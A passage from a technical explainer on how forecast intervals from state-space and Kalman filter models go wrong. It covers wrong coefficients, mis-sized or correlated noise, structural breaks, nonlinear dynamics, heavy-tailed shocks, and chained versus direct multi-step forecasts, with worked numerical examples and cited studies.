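One period ahead, the stated variance is 21.8 and the true variance is 25. The stated 95% interval is 100 ± 9.14, which extends 1.83 true standard deviations on each side and contains 93% of outcomes. Ten periods ahead, the stated variance is 44.0 and the true variance is 169. The interval is now 100 ± 13.0, which is one true standard deviation on each side, so it contains only 68% of outcomes.

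The opposite mistake makes the intervals too wide. If the quantity returns to 100 with A = 0.8 but the forecaster assumes a random walk, the ten-step interval is 100 ± 25.5, although 100 ± 13.0 would be enough. The table gives the coverage of the stated 95% interval in both cases.

| Periods ahead | Assumed A = 0.8, true A = 1 | Assumed A = 1, true A = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 96% |
| 5 | 81% | 99.6% |
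| 10 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 53% | over 99.9% |

If the quantity starts away from 100, the wrong coefficient also shifts the forecast mean. Starting from 110, a forecaster who assumes A = 0.8 predicts 108 for the next period and 101.1 for the tenth, while the true mean stays at 110. After k periods the forecast is too low by 10 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ), which approaches 10 as k grows. Coverage at ten steps falls further, from 68% to 58%.

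Assuming too much persistence can also make the central forecast much less accurate. Suppose a series follows a random walk with noise variance σ², but the forecaster uses a model with a randomly changing slope and no noise in the level. That model has two unit roots (eigenvalues of 1), while the random walk has only one, and its forecast repeats the latest change every period. The latest change is pure noise, so after k periods it adds k²σ² to the unavoidable error variance of kσ². At ten periods the total is 110σ², compared with 10σ² for the correct model. The variance stated by the wrong model is even larger, at 770σ², because every one-step error counts in the model as a lasting change of slope.

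Simulations in *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) show the same danger. Assuming too many unit roots made long-term forecasts much less accurate, whereas assuming too few, or including the wrong number of past values, made little difference. These results do not contradict the 68% figure, because the simulations measured the accuracy of central forecasts, not the coverage of intervals, and used estimated coefficients, which can be close to 1 when the true value is 1.

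### Process noise of the wrong size

An error in Q changes the stated variance of the forecast but not its mean. For a random walk, the error in the variance grows by the same amount each period, and the ratio of stated to true variance approaches the ratio of the assumed Q to the true Q. If the true Q is 16 and the forecaster uses 8, coverage is 89% one step ahead and 85% at ten steps, and it never falls below 83%. If the forecaster uses 32, coverage rises to about 99% at every horizon.

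Forecasters can introduce this error by changing the length of a period without rescaling Q. If a random walk has Q = 16 per day, it has Q = 112 per week. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, warn that if the entries of a noise matrix were set without regard to the dynamics, changing the time step invalidates any careful tuning.

A related mistake is to multiply the one-step error variance by k regardless of the model. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, points out that this rule is correct only for a random walk. For exponential smoothing without a slope (γ = 0 in the earlier formula), the correct multiplier with α = 0.3 and k = 10 is 1.81, so multiplying by 10 makes the interval more than twice as wide as it should be.

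### Noise that is correlated over time

The k-step formula adds the variances of the disturbances, which is right only if they are uncorrelated. Farmer and Lafond allow for correlation in technology costs by letting part of each disturbance carry over into the next period. Leaving out the drift, each change is

zₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁,

where the v's are independent with variance σ² and θ is the moving-average coefficient. Each change then has variance (1 + θ²)σ². A forecaster who knows the latest value and treats the changes as independent states a k-step variance of k(1 + θ²)σ².

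To find the true variance, add up the changes. Every v except the first and last appears twice, once with coefficient 1 and once with coefficient θ:

z₁ + … + zₖ = θv₀ + (1 + θ)(v₁ + … + vₖ₋₁) + vₖ.

The variance of this sum is

σ²[θ² + (k − 1)(1 + θ)² + 1] = σ²[k(1 + θ)² − 2θ].

Dividing by the stated variance gives

true variance / stated variance = [(1 + θ)² − 2θ/k] / (1 + θ²).

The ratio is 1 for k = 1 and tends to (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) as k grows. With θ = 0.63 it is 1.45 at two steps, 1.81 at ten and 1.90 in the limit. The stated 95% interval therefore has 95% coverage one step ahead, about 85% at ten steps and 84% at very long horizons. If the forecaster also estimates a drift from five past changes, the limit is lower, about 1.7, because five changes contain only four neighbouring pairs.

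The mean is also wrong, but its error does not grow with the horizon. The last disturbance, v₀, adds θv₀ to the next change, and a forecaster who ignores the correlation leaves this out. If v₀ was 5, every forecast is about 3.2 units too low.

The way people record data can create correlation. Many of Farmer and Lafond's costs are averages over a year, and yearly averages of a random walk have correlated changes even if the underlying changes are independent. For a quantity that moves continuously, the correlation between neighbouring yearly changes is 0.25, which makes the true long-horizon variance 1.5 times the variance calculated by assuming that yearly changes are independent.

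The ratio is larger when the correlations between disturbances fade more slowly. If each disturbance equals φ times the previous one plus new noise, the ratio tends to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 for φ = 0.5 and 19 for φ = 0.9. Farmer and Lafond also considered long memory, in which correlations fade so slowly that the variance grows faster than k and the ratio has no limit. They did not pursue it, because the simpler correlated model already matched the growth of the errors well.

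When successive changes are negatively correlated, they partly cancel, so the stated long-horizon variance is too large. With θ = −0.5, the true variance is a fifth of the stated one. Errors in the recorded values can produce this pattern, because a reading that is too high raises one change and lowers the next.

### A missing state variable

Suppose the quantity also moves up by 2 units each period because of an influence the forecaster left out of the state. This drift is half the standard deviation of the process noise, so it is hard to see in any single change. After k periods the bias is 2k and the squared bias is 4k², while the stated variance grows by only 16 per period. The stated 95% interval contains 93% of outcomes at one step ahead, 66% at ten steps and 40% at twenty. Nearly all the misses are above the interval.

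In this example, the stated variance describes the scatter of outcomes around the true mean, but not how far they fall from the forecast. If the quantity returned to a normal level with A = 0.8, the same push would produce a bias of 2(1 − 0.8ᵏ)/(1 − 0.8) after k steps, which levels off at 10.

Often the missing influence varies over time, as wind does. While it persists, it acts like a constant push, and the extra error variance grows roughly as k². Over horizons much longer than its typical duration, it acts like correlated noise, and the extra variance grows in proportion to k.

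### A break after the forecast

A model that is correct when a forecaster uses it can become wrong before the outcome arrives. Suppose A = 0.8 and the normal level is 100 through period 3, after which an event raises it to 120. The forecast interval contains 95% of outcomes in each of the first three periods. The forecast mean is too low by 4 units in period 4 and by 15.8 units in period 10, when the interval contains only 34% of outcomes. The bias approaches 20 units as the horizon grows, although the stated variance is correct throughout.

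If the event instead turns the process into a random walk, the mean stays at 100 but the forecast variance is too low. By period 10, the true variance is 147, the forecast variance is 44, and coverage is 72%.

Chatfield writes that the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war suddenly changed many economic series. He also describes a study by the statistician David Draper of ten econometric models that predicted the oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total forecast variance to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, the only part analysts usually report.

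### Why the stated variance does not react

The recursion for the variance uses A, Q and R but none of the measured values. If A, Q or R is wrong, the recursion computes the variance of a different process. *Linear theory for filtering nonlinear multiscale systems with model error* (2013) distinguishes the filter's own error covariance from the actual average squared error. The two are identical if the model is perfect and typically differ otherwise. Getting the variance right is not enough to make them match. In the paper's simplified model, infinitely many parameter choices reproduce the variance of the best possible filter, but most of them estimate the state badly.

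In the running example, a filter assumes A = 0.8 around 100 while the true process is a random walk, with Q = 16 and R = 24. Its stated variance settles at 11.9, a standard deviation of 3.4, even if the true value wanders to 140 and stays near there. Each period, the filter then pulls its estimate back towards 100 before it takes in the new reading. *Quantification of mismatch error in randomly switching linear state-space models* (2020) derives the general form of this effect, in which the difference between the true and assumed coefficients, multiplied by the state, enters the error as an extra input at every step.

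Here the estimate settles at about 133, which is 7 units too low, and the forecast for the next reading is about 127, which is 13 units too low. The stated variance is still 11.9. The ten-step forecast is even further off, at about 104 with a 95% interval of ± 13.

Frequent readings can make a wrong model hard to notice. The software paper *UltimateKalman* (2022) simulates a quantity that rises by exactly 0.2 at each step, while the filter assumes a random walk with noise of standard deviation 1. The noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 10, yet the estimates still follow the quantity well. In the long run such a filter lags by about 1.9 units, less than its computed standard deviation of 3.1. But a forecast 100 steps ahead would be about 22 units too low on average, slightly more than the ±20.5 of its 95% interval.

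### Checks on the one-step errors

If the model is right, the filter's one-step errors (its innovations) are uncorrelated and have the variance the filter computes. A forecaster can test both properties without knowing the true state.

A wrong coefficient usually makes the forecast errors correlated. In the example above, the readings exceed their forecasts by 13 units on average, so positive errors follow one another. In *Analysis, Detection and Correction of Misspecified Discrete Time State Space Models*, El Kolei and Patras (2018) use such correlation to detect the mistake and correct the model. They adjust the parameters until the differences between the readings and the filter's estimates are as close to uncorrelated as possible.

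In the simplest test, the true coefficient was 0.9 and the filter started with 0.8. Over 100 simulated records of 500 readings each, the corrected coefficient averaged 0.907, but its root mean squared error was 0.08, almost as large as the initial error of 0.1. The method was therefore nearly right on average but not reliable for a single record of that length.

Small correlations are also hard to detect. In a record of n independent errors, the sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so with 50 errors a 5% test detects only a sample correlation beyond about ±0.28. It would usually miss the correlation of 0.25 that comes from yearly averaging. If the forecaster has made Q, R and the initial variance too small by the same factor, the gains stay correct and the one-step errors remain uncorrelated, but every stated interval is too narrow.

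Comparing the size of the errors with their stated variance would reveal that mistake. The usual measure divides each squared error by its stated variance, and the average should be close to 1. However, errors in Q and R can offset each other. Suppose a random walk has Q = 16 and R = 24, but the filter assumes Q = 8 and R = 34.5. The one-step errors have a variance of about 55.6, which matches the stated variance, so the measure averages 1. But the stated forecast variance grows by 8 a period instead of 16, and the ten-step interval for the state covers it only 85% of the time. Successive one-step errors have a correlation of 0.19, which a test on 100 readings has only about an even chance of detecting.

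Checking a model against the data used to fit it is too lenient a test. Chatfield notes that when analysts choose and fit a model on the same data, the fit looks better than it is. He cites evidence that errors on new data tend to have a larger variance than the residuals.

### Checks at the horizon of interest

One-step errors show little about growth, so a forecaster can instead compare k-step forecasts with later outcomes. In *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-squared Statistic*, Lilly-Salkowski did this for two NASA satellites, Aqua and Aura, over 91 days, comparing 47-hour forecasts with later orbit estimates used in place of the true positions. The statistic is the squared three-dimensional position error relative to the stated covariance, so it should average 3 if that covariance is correct.

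For Aqua it averaged 3.29, which looked nearly right, but the assumed measurement noise was far too large. When Lilly-Salkowski reduced it, the average forecast error fell from 205 to 184 metres, while the statistic rose to 9.88. The excess measurement noise had compensated for uncertainty missing elsewhere in the model. Adding process noise helped only partly. In the final run, the statistic was 7.59 and the average error was 193 metres. The day-to-day standard deviation of forecast errors along the orbit was 158 metres, but the stated standard deviations varied by only 44 metres, so they did not separate easy days from difficult ones well.

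The statistic can even improve because the forecasts get worse. Aura's original intervals were too wide. A more detailed model of the spacecraft's shape increased the forecast errors, which brought them closer to the stated covariance. A forecaster therefore has to check the size of the errors as well as their ratio to the stated spread.

Long horizons also leave few independent tests. A record of 100 periods contains only ten ten-step forecasts that do not overlap. If the intervals actually cover 68% of outcomes and the forecaster rejects the model after three or more misses out of the ten, the forecaster still has about a one-in-three chance of accepting it.

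Checking past errors cannot detect a break that has not yet happened. In the example where the normal level rises to 120 after period 3, the model would pass every test up to the day of the forecast. A record with earlier breaks gives some idea of how often breaks happen and how large they are, which is one reason to set intervals from past errors, but the next break may be of a different kind.

### Adding process noise to allow for model error

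The most common remedy is to increase Q. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend adjusting Q until the stated error along the orbit grows at the rate seen in simulations or flight data. If many small, independent influences act on the system, their total is roughly Gaussian noise, and a larger Q is the right model.

For example, vents and thruster firings disturbed early crewed spaceflights at irregular times, and navigators called these disturbances FLAK, for "(un)-Fortunate Lack of Acceleration Knowledge". If such impulses have independent Gaussian sizes and occur at random at a constant average rate, they produce the same covariance as continuous white noise of a suitable strength.

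Extra process noise also reduces the filter's lag. Suppose the random walk in the running example has an unmodelled drift of 2 per period. With Q = 16, the filter lags by 1.6 units and has a mean squared error of 15.9, though its stated variance is 13.2. With Q = 32, the lag falls to 1.0 and the mean squared error to 15.0, while the stated variance is 16. Without the drift, the larger Q would have raised the error variance from 13.2 to 14.0.

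Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers*, analyse this trade-off for filters that estimate an unknown force. As the assumed noise in the force tends to infinity, the filter becomes an estimator that requires no assumptions about the force. That estimator is unbiased, but its estimates are so noisy that engineers seldom use it to control machines.

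Discount factors offer a simple way to choose Q. The forecaster picks a number δ between 0 and 1 and sets

Q = A²P(1 − δ)/δ, so that V = A²P/δ.

*Bayesian Dynamic Modeling and Monitoring of Network Flows* (2018) describes this as discounting past information. With δ = 0.9, uncertainty about the state grows by 11% each period before the next reading. For a random walk, the gain settles at 1 − δ, so a reading's weight in the estimate shrinks by the factor δ with each later reading. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) uses separate discount factors for trends, seasonal patterns and outside influences, because these components may change at different speeds.

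Forecasters usually choose δ by how well the resulting forecasts perform. The software package *exdqlm* (2026), for example, can use the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. But a δ that works well for one-step forecasts may give the wrong variance over several steps without new readings. In the running example, δ = 0.36 gives the correct one-step variance, 9/0.36 = 25. Dividing by 0.36 again at each later step would give a variance of about 246,000 after ten steps. Keeping Q fixed at its one-step value of 16 gives the correct variance, 169.

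### Why extra noise does not fit a persistent bias

A persistent model error acts like the unknown constant speed of the ship out of contact, while extra noise acts like the random shifts in its position. Carrassi and Vannitsem (2015), in *Deterministic treatment of model error in geophysical data assimilation*, derive how each affects the squared error in weather and soil models. Over short times, the contribution from a wrong parameter grows with the square of time, while the contribution from white noise grows in proportion to time.

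With the unmodelled drift of 2 per period and a correct starting belief, the mean squared forecast error k periods ahead is 9 + 16k + 4k². To make the forecast variance match this at ten periods, the forecaster has to raise Q from 16 to 56.

| Periods ahead | Actual mean squared error | Stated variance, Q = 16 | Stated variance, Q = 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 25 | 65 |
| 5 | 189 | 89 | 289 |
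| 10 | 569 | 169 | 569 |
| 20 | 1,929 | 329 | 1,129 |
| 40 | 7,049 | 649 | 2,249 |

The larger Q gives intervals that are too wide before period 10 and too narrow after it. No constant Q can give the right width at every horizon, but fitting a separate model to each horizon would remove the need for one.

Excess variance at short horizons also harms the filter. *Model error and sequential data assimilation. A deterministic formulation* (2008) compared the two treatments and found that the white-noise assumption seemed to overestimate the forecast error, so the filter gave too much weight to the observations. Treating the error as persistent gave better estimates for every observation error and observation interval it considered.

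If the forecaster suspects a persistent bias, the better remedy is to add it to the state, as with an estimated drift. A drift with mean zero and variance 4 adds 4k² to the stated variance, which then equals the actual mean squared error in the table at every horizon. If the readings contain too little information to estimate the bias, the forecaster can treat it as a "consider" parameter, including its uncertainty in the variance without updating its value. Leaving out such parameters can make the stated covariance too small, which Carpenter and D'Souza say engineers sometimes call "filter smugness".

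The forecaster still has to decide how long to assume the bias will last. If the model treats it as constant, its estimated variance eventually falls almost to zero and the filter stops responding to changes in it. If the model treats it as a random walk, its variance grows without limit during a long gap in the data. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a bias that gradually returns to zero, with a limited variance. The forecaster has to choose its size and duration, and a short record contains little information about either.

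## Nonlinear change and noise that is not Gaussian

All the errors in the last section arose in processes that were themselves linear and Gaussian. Many real systems are neither. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, air resistance grows with the square of speed, and some shocks are far larger than a Gaussian distribution would allow. The transition model then takes the more general form

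next state = f(x) + w,

where f can be any function and w can have any distribution.

### What a curved rule does to a Gaussian belief

A linear rule stretches the state's distribution by the same factor everywhere, so a Gaussian stays Gaussian. A nonlinear rule f stretches the distribution where f is steep and squeezes it where f is flat, so the result can be lopsided or have several peaks. Särkkä and Svensson point out that such a distribution is generally impractical to handle directly.

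Suppose that f(x) = x², the belief is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no process noise. The next state cannot be negative. Its mean is the average of x², which is 1. The average of x⁴ is 3, so the variance is 3 − 1² = 2. Applying f to the mean gives 0, the lowest possible outcome. Errors on the two sides of the mean no longer cancel, because states of +1 and −1 both lead to 1. The same effect separates the mean from the median when a forecast made in logarithms is converted back to the original scale.

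For a smooth rule, a better approximation uses the slope f′ at the mean of the belief and the curvature f″, the rate at which the slope changes:

mean ≈ f(μ) + ½f″(μ)P, variance ≈ f′(μ)²P + ½(f″(μ)P)² + Q.

Hendeby and Gustafsson, in *On Nonlinear Transformations of Gaussian Distributions*, derive the terms in f″ from a second-order Taylor expansion, and the resulting formulas are exact if f is quadratic. In the squared example f″ is 2, so they give a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. If the belief had mean 10 instead of 0, the mean would be 101 and the variance 402, while the formulas without the f″ terms would give 100 and 400. The relative difference is small because the curve near 10 is almost straight over the width of the belief.

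### A ball on a ridge

A ball that starts slightly to one side of the top of a ridge between two valleys will roll into the valley on that side. The forecaster cannot tell which side that is, so the mean forecast is the top of the ridge, where the ball is least likely to be.

Suppose the ball's speed at position x is x − x³, with the ridge at 0 and the valley floors at −1 and 1. The belief about the starting position has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. After five units of time, the ball has only a 3% chance of being within 0.5 of the ridge. A Gaussian with the correct mean of 0 and the correct standard deviation of about 0.96 puts that chance at 40%. A linear model that matches the slope of x − x³ at the ridge is even less accurate. It predicts that the ball will accelerate away forever and gives a standard deviation of 14.8 after the same five units of time, although the ball never gets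 past the valley floors.

*Stochastic calculus* analyses a related case in which a ball sits in a valley whose floor gradually turns into a ridge. Noise in effect gives the ball a random starting point, and its later path is almost deterministic. The paper calculates when the distribution of the ball's position changes from one peak to two. Two narrow Gaussians, one for the valley on each side of the ridge, describe the later distribution much better than a single wide one.

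### Four approximations

The extended Kalman filter linearises the model by replacing the curve f with its tangent at the current mean μ. The forecaster takes f(μ) as the new mean, uses the slope f′(μ) as A in the one-step variance formula, and draws a new tangent at the new mean before the next step. In the squared example, the tangent at 0 is flat, so the forecast is 0 with variance 0.

Särkkä and Svensson still recommend trying this method first, because engineers have relied on it for over half a century. In their simulation of a swinging pendulum, its root mean squared error was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the best alternatives and 0.32 for the noise in the measurements. For a turning vehicle observed by four radars, it was almost as accurate as a more elaborate method. In both simulations, frequent measurements corrected the filter, but a forecast several steps ahead has no measurements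 to correct it along the way.

The unscented transform keeps the true rule f and replaces the belief with a few chosen points. For a single quantity, these are μ, with weight κ/(1 + κ), and μ ± √((1 + κ)P), each with weight 1/(2(1 + κ)). The forecaster chooses κ, applies f to each point, takes the weighted mean and variance of the results, and adds Q to the variance.

With κ = 2, the points in the squared example are 0 and ±1.73. Their squares are 0, 3 and 3, with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 2, both correct. With κ = 0, only the points −1 and 1 have weight. Both have a square of 1, so the mean is right but the variance is 0.

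The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the transform as matching the mean and covariance to at least second order, but this does not make the variance exact for a quadratic rule. In *Some Relations Between Extended and Unscented Kalman Filters*, Gustafsson and Hendeby (2012) test the transform on the sum of the squares of several independent standard Gaussians. Every version they tested gave the right mean, but the variance was often wrong. For five Gaussians the true variance is 10, while with their usual settings the original version gives −10, a later one gives 50, and a third gives 0.

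**Exact matching.** The forecaster can instead calculate the true mean and variance of the next state by integration and use a Gaussian with those values. In the squared example, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. For most rules the integrals have no formula, and the number of points needed by a common numerical method grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Even with perfect integration, the Gaussian has the wrong shape. In the squared example, it gives a 24% probability to negative values, which are impossible.

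Simulating paths works the same way with a nonlinear rule as it does for totals over several periods. It preserves the shape of the forecast and leaves only sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of paths. Chosen points can estimate a mean with less computation. With 100 random draws, the estimated mean of x² is typically off by 0.14, while the three points above give it exactly. *Ensemble Kalman filter with the unscented transform* (2009) compares the two approaches in general by expanding the rule in a Taylor series.

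### What happens after repeated steps

The table shows the mean, with the variance in brackets, after the forecaster squares the state once, twice and three times. With κ = 2, the unscented transform gives the same results here as exact matching.

| Periods ahead | True values | Linearisation | Points, κ = 0 | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (2) |
| 2 | 3 (96) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 3 (16) |
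| 3 | 105 (2,016,000) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 25 (1,088) |

Linearisation and the two-point version lose all the uncertainty in the first step and never recover it. Exact matching loses only the shape of the distribution in that step. But the variance of a square depends on how heavy the tails are, so the variance at the second step is too small, which makes the mean at the third step too small as well.

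Simulation has no such bias, but its averages for later periods depend mostly on rare extreme paths. With 10,000 paths, the estimated mean after three periods is typically off by about 14. The median is much easier to estimate. It is only 0.04, whereas the Gaussian from exact matching has a median of 25.

Squaring three times is a severe test, but many transition rules are nearly linear over the range of likely states. Gustafsson and Hendeby expect linearisation to work well when the curvature terms for the mean and variance are negligible compared with the noise. *Unscented and Higher-Order Linear Covariance Fidelity Checks and Measures of Non-Gaussianity* (2025) uses the unscented transform and a second-order expansion to check whether a linearised covariance is accurate enough.

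Engineers also compensate by assuming more noise than they believe there is, which Gustafsson and Hendeby recommend in *Extended Kalman Filter*. In the squared example, this would widen the interval but leave it centred on 0. If no Gaussian approximation works, Särkkä and Svensson use particle methods, which represent the belief by a large weighted sample. These methods take a lot of computation, so they advise sampling only the parts of the problem that have no adequate formula.

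### A rule learned from data

A forecaster who does not know f must learn it from past transitions, for example by fitting a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The fitted process gives a mean g(x) and a variance s²(x) for the state that follows any present state x. The variance is small near states in the data and larger far from them.

The usual way to forecast several steps ahead is to feed each predicted mean back in as if it were the exact state. Cao, Lai and Alam (2016), in *Gaussian Process Model Predictive Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, point out that this ignores the uncertainty that each prediction adds. The correct variance is

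V = average of s²(x) + variance of g(x),

with both taken over the belief about x. If g(x) = Ax + d and s² is always Q, this is the familiar A²P + Q.

The average of s² can be much larger than its value at the mean state. Suppose the state has a 90% chance of being in a well-explored region, where s² is 1, and a 10% chance of being in an unfamiliar one, where s² is 25. The average is 3.4, but a forecaster who uses only the mean state will assume 1.

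The full forecast distribution again has no formula, so Cao and colleagues describe matching its mean and variance or simulating it. Matching takes time proportional to the square of the number of past transitions. It also treats the error in the learned rule as independent noise at each step, although a rule that predicts too high a value at some state does so every time the path returns there. The errors can therefore accumulate like those from an unknown constant speed.

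### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average, although the state stays within a limited range. An example is a runner on a circular 1 km track whose distance past the starting line doubles each period, with whole laps subtracted, so 300 m becomes 600 m and then 200 m.

Any small error in the position doubles as well. An initial error of 1 mm is about 1 m after 10 periods and 33 m after 15. After about 20 periods, the runner could be almost anywhere on the track. The error then stops growing because two positions on the track are never more than 500 m apart. In other chaotic systems the growth factor varies with the state, but errors likewise level off once they are as large as the difference between two states chosen at random.

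Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately, with an error of a micrometre instead of a millimetre, therefore extends the useful forecast by only about 10 periods.

No single coefficient A can reproduce both stages. With A = 2, the linear formula gives the right growth at first, but after 30 periods it turns an error of 1 mm into one of more than 1,000 km. With A between −1 and 1, the variance levels off, but it grows fastest at the start. A forecaster who fits a linear rule to a long record of the runner's distances from the line will find A = 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 250 m. This fitted model gives the correct long-run standard deviation, 289 m, but one period ahead it gives about 250 m, when the true rule would give 2 mm.

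Gu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic forecast of nonlinear dynamical systems with uncertainty quantification*, tested a Gaussian-process model on Lorenz 96, a chaotic system that represents an atmospheric quantity at equally spaced points around a circle. They computed the uncertainty by sampling, and could tell from it when the forecast errors had become large. In a second test, on a quantum system, they left out inputs such as the external field. They warn that such omissions can make the stated uncertainty less accurate.

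### Shocks that are not Gaussian

If the transition rule is linear and the shocks are independent with finite variance, the variance formulas hold even when the shocks are not Gaussian, but the shape of the forecast distribution can change.

Suppose each shock is Gaussian with a standard deviation that is 4/3 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. The overall variance is 0.9 × 1.78 + 0.1 × 144 = 16, the same as Q in the running example. The usual 95% interval for one shock, ±7.84, contains 94.9% of them, so a check of its coverage would not show that the shocks are not Gaussian. But 1.8% of the shocks are more than four overall standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.006% for a Gaussian.

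In a random walk from a known starting value, these heavy tails fade as the shocks add up. The probability of an error beyond four standard deviations falls to 0.2% after 10 periods and 0.02% after 100.

Under mean reversion the forecast error never becomes fully Gaussian, because the latest shocks keep most of the weight. One measure of the difference is the excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised error minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian and 21.3 for one of these shocks. In the random walk it falls in proportion to 1/k, to 2.1 after 10 periods and 0.2 after 100. In a mean-reverting process it settles at the value for one shock multiplied by (1 − A²)/(1 + A²), which is 4.7 for A = 0.8 and 12.8 for A = 0.5.

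The Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance, has the density

p(w) = s/(π(s² + w²)).

A Cauchy shock w with scale s has half of its probability within s of zero, but 95% only within 12.7s. When independent Cauchy shocks are added, their scales add, whereas for Gaussian shocks the variances add. This follows from the average of cos(tw), which for any number t is e^(−s|t|) for a Cauchy shock and e^(−Qt²/2) for a Gaussian shock with mean zero and variance Q. These averages multiply when independent symmetric shocks are added, so after k periods s becomes ks and Q becomes kQ.

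The spread of a Cauchy random walk is therefore proportional to k, not √k, and its shape never becomes Gaussian. With s = 1, the 95% interval is ±12.7 after one period and ±1,271 after 100. An interval that is correct for one period and then widened in proportion to √k contains only 58% of outcomes after 100 periods. With mean reversion, the spread approaches s/(1 − |A|), which is 5s for A = 0.8.

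A forecaster might not notice that the variance is infinite, because any finite record gives a finite estimate. But the estimate does not converge as the record gets longer, and one new extreme value can make it several times larger.

Heavy-tailed noise and a nonlinear rule can together produce distribution shapes that neither would produce alone. *Multimodal stationary states under Cauchy noise* (2019) describes how the long-run distribution can have two peaks even in a single valley, if its sides are steep enough. A large shock throws the state far up one side. The state returns quickly at first but slows where the floor flattens, so it spends much of its time on either side of the centre. If there are two valleys, a single shock can carry the state over the ridge between them.

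## Chained forecasts compared with direct forecasts

A chained forecast reaches period 5 by applying a one-period model five times. A forecaster can instead make a direct forecast by regressing each past value on the value five periods before it, choosing the coefficient that minimizes the sum of squared errors, and then applying the fitted model once.

### Three ways to fit a forecast

Suppose the readings are deviations from a known mean, and the forecaster uses only the latest one, y. To make chained forecasts, the forecaster regresses each reading on the one before it to get a coefficient g, then forecasts gᵏy for k periods ahead. To make direct forecasts, the forecaster runs a separate regression for each horizon from one to five periods, and the coefficients b₁, b₂, …, b₅ need not be powers of a single number. An intermediate method keeps the chained form but chooses g to minimise the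 total squared error of the forecasts gy, g²y, …, g⁵y.

Chaining needs only one coefficient, g, for every horizon, and the powers of g are right if the one-step model is right. Chaining a wrong model repeats its error at every step, while each direct coefficient is fitted to outcomes at the horizon it is used to forecast. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) traces the idea that direct forecasts can be more accurate back at least to a 1961 paper by the statistician David Cox.

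### The price of separate coefficients

When the one-step model is right, both methods estimate the same number, Aᵏ. In a long record of n exact observations, the variances of the two estimates are approximately

chained: k²A²ᵏ⁻²(1 − A²)/n,

direct: [(1 + A²)(1 − A²ᵏ)/(1 − A²) − 2kA²ᵏ]/n.

They are equal for k = 1. The table uses them to show the standard deviation that estimating the coefficient adds to the central forecast in the earlier example, where A = 0.8, there are 36 observations and the quantity is now 20 units above its mean.

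| Periods ahead | Chained | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 7.1 |

At 20 periods the true coefficient is 0.01. The chained estimate is almost certain to be close to that, because it is the 20th power of a number well below 1. The direct regression estimates the coefficient without this constraint, so chance patterns in the record can easily produce an estimate of 0.3.

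A direct regression also has less data than it appears to. Neighbouring five-step errors share four of their five disturbances, so 36 observations contain only about seven separate five-step periods. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2010) developed an estimation method that allows for this overlap. The method often made direct forecasts more accurate, mainly in models with several variables.

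### A hidden state with noisy readings

Now suppose that the forecaster sees the state only through noisy readings. The state has A = 0.9 and a stationary variance of 100, and the observation noise also has variance 100, so half the variance of each reading is noise. Readings k periods apart have covariance 0.9ᵏ × 100, and each has variance 200. The best coefficient on the latest reading is therefore

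bₖ = 0.9ᵏ × 100/200 = 0.9ᵏ/2,

which is 0.45 for one period ahead and 0.295 for five. Chaining the one-step regression gives 0.45⁵ = 0.018. If the latest reading is 20 units above the mean, the direct forecast for period 5 is 5.9 units above it and the chained forecast only 0.4.

The coefficient 0.45 is the product of 0.9, the true persistence of the state, and 0.5, a correction for the noise in the reading. Chaining applies this correction five times, but the forecast needs it only once because there is only one noisy reading.

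The intermediate method gives g = 0.69 for horizons of one to five periods. This value is too high for forecasting one period ahead, and its fifth power, 0.156, is still too low for forecasting five periods ahead.

A filter with the correct hidden state avoids the problem without any direct fitting. If it has only one reading, its gain is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so it estimates the state as half the reading. Applying A = 0.9 five times to that estimate gives 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.295 times the reading, which equals the direct forecast. With a long record, the filter is more accurate because it combines all the readings. Its gain settles at 0.304 and the variance of its estimate at 30.4. The table compares the mean squared errors in forecasting a reading, with all coefficients at their long-run values.

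| Method | One period ahead | Five periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chained regression | 160 | 198 |
| Intermediate method | 171 | 186 |
| Direct regressions | 160 | 183 |
| Filter with the correct state | 144 | 176 |
| Always forecasting the mean | 200 | 200 |

The chained regression is barely better than forecasting the mean, but its intervals have almost the right coverage. Its predicted five-step variance is about 200, close to the actual 198.

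Another remedy is to add past readings (lags) to the one-step regression. The filter's one-step forecast is a weighted sum of all past readings, each weighted 37% less than the one after it. The last four readings have 85% of the total weight and the last twelve over 99%, so a chained regression with enough lags comes close to the filter. However, the forecaster then has to estimate more coefficients.

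### The general result for linear systems

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the three methods for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a transition matrix whose eigenvalues are all below 1 in absolute value. The system may also have known inputs, such as control settings. Each method forecasts the next H measurements from the latest measurement and the inputs, and its score is the total squared error over all H periods.

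When the measurement reveals the whole state exactly, all three methods approach the best possible forecast as the number of observations N grows, with an excess error proportional to 1/N. Somalwar and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large N, chaining has the smallest excess error and direct fitting the largest, though ties are possible.

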